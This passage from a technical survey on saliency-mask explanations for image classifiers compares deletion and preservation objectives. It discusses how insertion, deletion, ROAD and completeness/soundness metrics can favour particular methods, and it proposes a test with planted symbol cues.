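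*MOXIE* (2026), a method for biomedical images, avoids choosing weights by returning a Pareto front, the set of regions that no other region beats on one goal without doing worse on another. Its goals are to preserve the prediction and to keep the region small, but deletion could be added as a third. The front would then include A for the redundant cues, with a sufficiency error of 0.05 and a necessity error of 0.88, and B for the jointly required cues, with errors of 0.89 and 0.03, making the difference between preservation and deletion easy to see. However, the front would drop B in the redundant case because A does slightly better on both tests, so a reader would not learn that B is also enough to preserve the prediction.

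A list of minimal sufficient regions contains the most information. If adding evidence never lowers the score, the complete list also determines every minimal destroying region, by the hitting-set relation that Ignatiev and colleagues proved. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example with the same structure as the jointly required cues. The example's only minimal sufficient set contains features 2 and 3, so changing either one can reverse the prediction.

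The list may be too long to compute or read. The k-of-n rule gives the most regions when k is half of n, and Chockler and colleagues prove that no picture can have more than that. Even on a grid of 49 patches, the limit is about 63 trillion regions.

In practice, lists of sufficient regions are usually much shorter when little overlap is allowed. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that only about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet images had more than one sufficient region when regions could share at most one patch. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) still uses the same kind of search, collecting as many regions as it can that keep 90% of the original score.

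An incomplete list can mislead about deletion. If a search finds only {A} in the redundant example, the list implies that hiding A is enough to destroy the classification, but the score would still be 0.90. A simple check is to hide all the listed regions together and run the classifier again. If the score stays high, the search has missed at least one sufficient region. A low score does not prove the list is complete, because hiding the listed regions may also hide part of a missed one.

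## Whether evaluation can favour one objective

Papers on saliency masks usually support a new method with its scores on the deletion and insertion metrics. These metrics make much the same edits to the picture as the objectives do, so a method may score well simply because its search optimized what the metric measures. A good score may therefore not be a reason to prefer the objective behind the method.

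### Metrics that match an objective

Wagner and colleagues used deletion masks from their method, FGVis, to rank the pixels of ImageNet's validation images, then scored the rankings on the deletion metric, where lower is better. FGVis scored 0.0644 on ResNet-50 and 0.0636 on VGG16, while RISE, the best of four other methods, scored 0.1076 and 0.0980. Wagner and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the fine detail of their masks. However, none of the other four methods optimizes a mask for deletion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of detail from that of the objective.

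Dabkowski and Gal proposed a metric that leans the other way. It takes the tightest box around the salient region, crops the picture to that box, stretches the crop to the classifier's input size and reads the probability $p$ of the class. If $a$ is the fraction of the picture inside the box, the score is

$$s = \log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

Cropping has the advantage of needing no replacement content. Dabkowski and Gal call their metric "almost a direct translation of the SSR". It doesn't test the effect of removing the region, although their loss does. Lower scores are again better. On GoogLeNet, their masks scored 0.318, close to the 0.284 for hand-drawn boxes and better than the 0.415 for the best other saliency method they tested.

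Suppose the two dogs from the earlier example stand at opposite ends of the picture. A box around one dog covers 20% of the picture and scores −1.50. A box around both might cover 90% and would score −0.05, so the metric strongly favours the mask that covers only one dog.

The deletion and insertion metrics match the objectives less directly, because they have no size penalty. To see the effect in the two-cue examples, suppose each cue fills a fifth of the picture, and the metrics delete or insert pixels with the same mask value in random order, one cue-sized batch at a time.

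| Evidence | Mask | Deletion metric (lower is better) | Insertion metric (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Deletion: both cues | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Redundant | Preservation: A | **0.56** | 0.85 |
| Jointly required | Deletion: B | 0.13 | **0.43** |
| Jointly required | Preservation: both cues | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The mask covering both cues scores at least slightly better on both metrics, whether the cues are redundant or jointly required. The gap is clear on the deletion metric only when the cues are redundant and the preservation mask omits one, and on the insertion metric only when the cues are jointly required and the deletion mask omits one. Each metric mainly penalizes the omissions of the opposite objective, so the objective that scores better overall depends on how much redundant evidence the test images contain.

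### Good scores without good evidence

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fong and Vedaldi's masks did worse on the deletion metric than a random ranking of the pixels, scoring 0.58 against 0.45 (lower is better), even though they were optimized for deletion and the metric should suit them best. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the metric gives little signal on the datasets they used.

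A likely reason is that scattered holes lower the score wherever they fall, while a smooth mask removes one compact patch. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about the damage from isolated missing pixels. FGVis also removes fine, scattered pixels, so some of its advantage may come from this damage.

The insertion metric has a different weakness, in that a mask can score well without containing any information about the classifier. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, a smooth blob at the centre of every picture scored 0.74, the same as their own preservation method and higher than the 0.68 for *iGOS++*. Photographs usually have their subject near the middle, so the blob often covers it. The blob also beat Dabkowski and Gal's masks on the crop-based metric, where lower is better, with −0.97 against −0.85.

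In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) set out to game the insertion and deletion metrics with a method called SHAPE. It hides random parts of a picture and gives each pixel the average drop in the model's score over the masks that hide it. On ResNet-101, SHAPE beat RISE on both metrics, with 0.844 against 0.788 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.088 against 0.150 for deletion (lower is better). Most of SHAPE's maps are scattered blotches that people can't interpret.

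SHAPE's good insertion score is less surprising than it looks. RISE gives each pixel the average score over the masks that leave it visible. Let $q$ be the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible, $v$ the average score when it does and $h$ the average score when it doesn't. The average over all masks is then

$$qv + (1-q)h$$

This total is the same for every pixel, so a pixel with a higher $v$ has a lower $h$ and therefore a larger drop. If the two methods used the same masks, and enough of them, they would rank the pixels identically. A removal-based method that averages over random masks can therefore do well on insertion, even though searches for a smallest region give different answers.

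Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that evaluation still needs human judgement. Their maps show that good scores don't guarantee a useful explanation. But Carter and colleagues found that a network can rely on patterns that people don't recognize, so the maps could still be right about the network.

### SEAMS and iGOS++ on newer networks

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with *iGOS++* and extremal perturbations on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. SEAMS and extremal perturbations use preservation, while *iGOS++* combines deletion and preservation. SEAMS came first on tests called "pixel deletion" and "insertion", which can give the impression that a preservation method did best at both deletion and preservation.

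The "pixel deletion" test removes the least relevant pixels first, and a high score is good. Like insertion, it measures how well the top-ranked pixels preserve the class score. The test that does correspond to the deletion metric uses ROAD, a procedure from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) that can remove pixels in either order. ROAD estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours instead of painting them grey.

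| Test | Network | SEAMS | *iGOS++* | Extremal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant removed first, grey fill (higher is better) | ViT-B/16 | **68.1** | 59.3 | 55.7 |
| | DeiT-III-B/16 | **71.6** | 65.3 | 56.5 |
| Most relevant restored first, grey fill (higher is better) | ViT-B/16 | **64.9** | 53.2 | 48.8 |
| | DeiT-III-B/16 | **66.3** | 58.2 | 48.8 |
| Most relevant removed first, ROAD fill (lower is better) | ViT-B/16 | 39.7 | **27.4** | 44.4 |
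| | DeiT-III-B/16 | 39.2 | **27.9** | 47.8 |

The published confidence intervals imply about 400 pictures per network. Trędowicz and colleagues also give effect sizes, where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means one method did better on every picture. SEAMS had an advantage over *iGOS++* of 0.76 and 0.58 on the first test and 0.83 and 0.62 on the second. On the third, *iGOS++* had an advantage over SEAMS of 0.70 and 0.59. The result therefore reverses with the order of removal and is about equally strong in both directions.

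This fits the idea that each test favours the methods that optimize for it, but the objective is not the only influence. LeGrad, a transformer method that doesn't optimize a mask, did better than *iGOS++* on the third test, with 23.2 and 23.7. SEAMS and extremal perturbations both use preservation, yet SEAMS beat extremal perturbations by 12 to 18 points on the first two tests, a larger gap than the one between SEAMS and *iGOS++*.

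The fill used to replace removed pixels can also change which method scores higher. When the least relevant pixels were removed first on ViT-B/16, SEAMS scored 68.1 with grey fill, compared with 54.0 for integrated gradients, a common gradient-based method. With ROAD's fill, SEAMS scored 80.2 and integrated gradients scored 83.1. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that integrated gradients ranks evidence against the class as least relevant, so removing those pixels first raises the score.

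Two further results show that such tests only loosely track the goal of a smallest sufficient region, because a search can get better at its own objective and still score lower. Both come from the test described earlier, in which Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's method. On 100 pictures, masks from a 50-step search kept an average probability of 79.6%, compared with 73.1% after 500 steps. The longer search produced smaller masks, so more of the 10% consisted of pixels that the masks hadn't properly ranked.

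They also ran this test with random pixels on a smaller transformer. Keeping a random 10% of the pixels gave a probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for integrated gradients. ROAD can reconstruct much of a picture from evenly scattered pixels, so a method scores higher by spreading out its selection, whether or not those pixels contain the most important evidence.

### Data with known relevant features

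All these tests evaluate masks using the classifier's own score. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) instead compares the objectives on artificial data where the relevant inputs are known. The data consist of 1,000 time series, each with 200 steps and three features. A hidden state switches between 0 and 1. The label depends on the second feature in state 0 and on the third in state 1, and the first feature never affects it.

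Enguehard trained a small recurrent network to predict the labels, then searched for masks over the inputs while a second network learned the replacement content. Precision is the share of selected values that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant values that the mask selects. Both are measured as the area under a curve over a range of cut-offs.

| Objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
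| Preservation | **0.885** | 0.781 |
| Deletion | 0.346 | **0.863** |

One of the three values is relevant at each step, so a mask that selected everything would have a precision of 0.333. The deletion masks were barely more precise than that.

Enguehard had to change the deletion loss, so this result may not show a clear advantage for preservation. The original loss moves the prediction as far as possible from its starting value, which is hard to optimize because there is no definite target. The new loss moves it towards the prediction that the network makes when every input is zero. Enguehard suggests that this less straightforward goal may explain deletion's poor result. A mask may need to remove much more to reach one particular output than to lower a score.

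The weight of the size penalty also affects the results. For preservation, precision was 0.89 at a weight of 1, but 0.30 at 10 and 0.63 at 0.1. A weight that suits preservation could be a poor choice for deletion.

The known answers are also based on how the data were generated, which may differ from how the network makes its predictions. The network is not given the hidden state and must infer it from the features, whose averages depend on the state. A deletion mask that includes this evidence of the state loses precision, even if the network uses it.

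### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues propose two measures that take the other labels into account. A method should be able to find evidence for the labels that the classifier considers likely, and should fail for the others. For each label, let $f$ be its probability on the whole picture and $g$ the area under the insertion curve for the map that the method makes for that label. Then

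$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{\max(g,\,0.01)}{f},\,1\right) \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{\max(f,\,0.001)}{g},\,1\right)$$

A method's score for a picture is its worst result over all labels. In one example, the classifier gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Maps made with a weak smoothness penalty have insertion areas of 0.70 and 0.29 for these labels. Their completeness is perfect, but the area for "desktop computer" is more than twice the classifier's probability, so their soundness is only 0.44. With a penalty ten times as strong, completeness drops to 0.97 and soundness rises to 0.89.

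Soundness is a useful test for artefacts. It would detect a search like the one that got Wagner and colleagues' lizard labelled "limousine". However, a method can avoid the test by returning the same mask for every label. Phang and colleagues' method does this, and its soundness of 0.84 equals that of Gupta and colleagues' own method.

Completeness and soundness favour the preservation objective because both are computed from the insertion curve, and neither involves removing the selected region. A mask that covers only one of two dogs isn't penalized for missing the other. On Imagenette, Gupta and colleagues' preservation masks scored 0.84 on both measures, while Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks scored 0.57 for completeness and 0.60 for soundness. The deletion masks did poorly on a test of preservation, but their scores are little evidence of whether they met the deletion objective.

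Soundness has no simple counterpart for deletion. An unlikely label already has a low score, so any mask appears to destroy it.

### Removing pixels in both orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the details of a test affect which saliency method ranks first. They used 100 ImageNet pictures and 40 set-ups, which combined five kinds of fill, four segment sizes and two networks. They got 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most influential segments first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first. With that much choice, a researcher could find a test that ranks almost any method first.

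They attribute much of the disagreement to the effect of removing segments at random. Let $R$ be the average score during random removal. When the most influential segments go first, a perfect ranking can improve on random removal by at most $R$, because the score can't fall below zero. When the least influential go first, it can improve by at most $1 - R$, because the score can't rise above one.

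A crude fill damages the picture quickly and makes $R$ small, so methods have little room to differ on deletion. A realistic fill makes $R$ large, so they have little room to differ on preservation. This matches the measurements, in which the spread between methods grew as $R$ rose when the most influential segments were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank when the least influential were removed first (−0.92).

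They fix this by subtracting one area from the other, which cancels $R$. The combined measure produced only seven rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the table. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a newer type of vision network, also uses both removal orders in one score. It tests 1,000 pictures with an average-colour fill, then repeats the test with blur.

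A consistent measure isn't necessarily a neutral one. If $S$ is the set of top-ranked segments, removing the others leaves $f(S)$, and removing $S$ leaves $f(N \setminus S)$. The combined measure is therefore the average of

$$f(S) - f(N \setminus S)$$

over all sizes of $S$. This is the quantity that Fong and colleagues' hybrid maximizes at a fixed area, so the measure favours the combined objective in the same way that the deletion metric favours deletion.

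Evaluation can't rank deletion against preservation in general. In the two-cue examples, the mask over both cues scores 0.57 and the mask over one cue scores about 0.3, whether the cues are redundant or jointly required. Deletion scores higher in the first case, and preservation scores higher by almost exactly the same margin in the second.

### A test with planted cues

No score can settle whether someone should want the SSR or the SDR, because that depends on what they need to know. A test can measure how reliably each objective finds the region it seeks, provided that both regions are known and equally hard to find. Artificial pictures would make this possible:

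1. Draw small symbols on varied backgrounds. Two of them, A and B, determine the label, and the rest are decoys.
2. Train one network to give the label when A or B is present, and another to give it only when both are.
3. Check what each network learned by redrawing the same picture with every combination of symbols. This needs no replacement content, because the background is known.
4. Run the deletion and preservation searches on pictures that contain both A and B, with the same fill, grid, penalties and starting mask.
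5. Compare each mask with the known SSR or SDR, and count any area that falls on decoys or background.

A fair comparison tests preservation and deletion on different networks, because on the same network their targets differ in size. Preservation on the "or" network and deletion on the "and" network should each select one symbol, while preservation on the "and" network and deletion on the "or" network should each select two.

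The mirror-image score $f^*$ from the previous section shows why this pairing is fair. If one network's score is $f$ and the other's is $f^*$, the deletion loss on the second is

$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + f^*(N \setminus S) = \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f(S) + f(N) + f(\emptyset)$$

which is the preservation loss on the first plus a constant. At the level of whole symbols, the two searches are the same problem. If deletion still finds its target less often, the cause must be something that the symbol-level scores leave out, such as artefacts, the fill or the response to half-hidden symbols. Two trained networks would never mirror each other exactly, but the scores from step 3 would show which pairs of pictures come close enough to compare.

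The same pairing works for larger sets of symbols. With four symbols, a network that requires any two mirrors one that requires any three, so the test could also cover distributed evidence. Enguehard's experiment has known answers but lacks the planted logic, because only one value matters at each step and nothing in the labels is redundant or jointly required.

Networks trained on simple symbols may be easier or harder to fool than networks trained on photographs. Pasting the symbols into real photographs and fine-tuning an ImageNet network on the resulting images would bring the test closer to ordinary use. Step 3 would still work, because the original photograph shows what lies behind each symbol.
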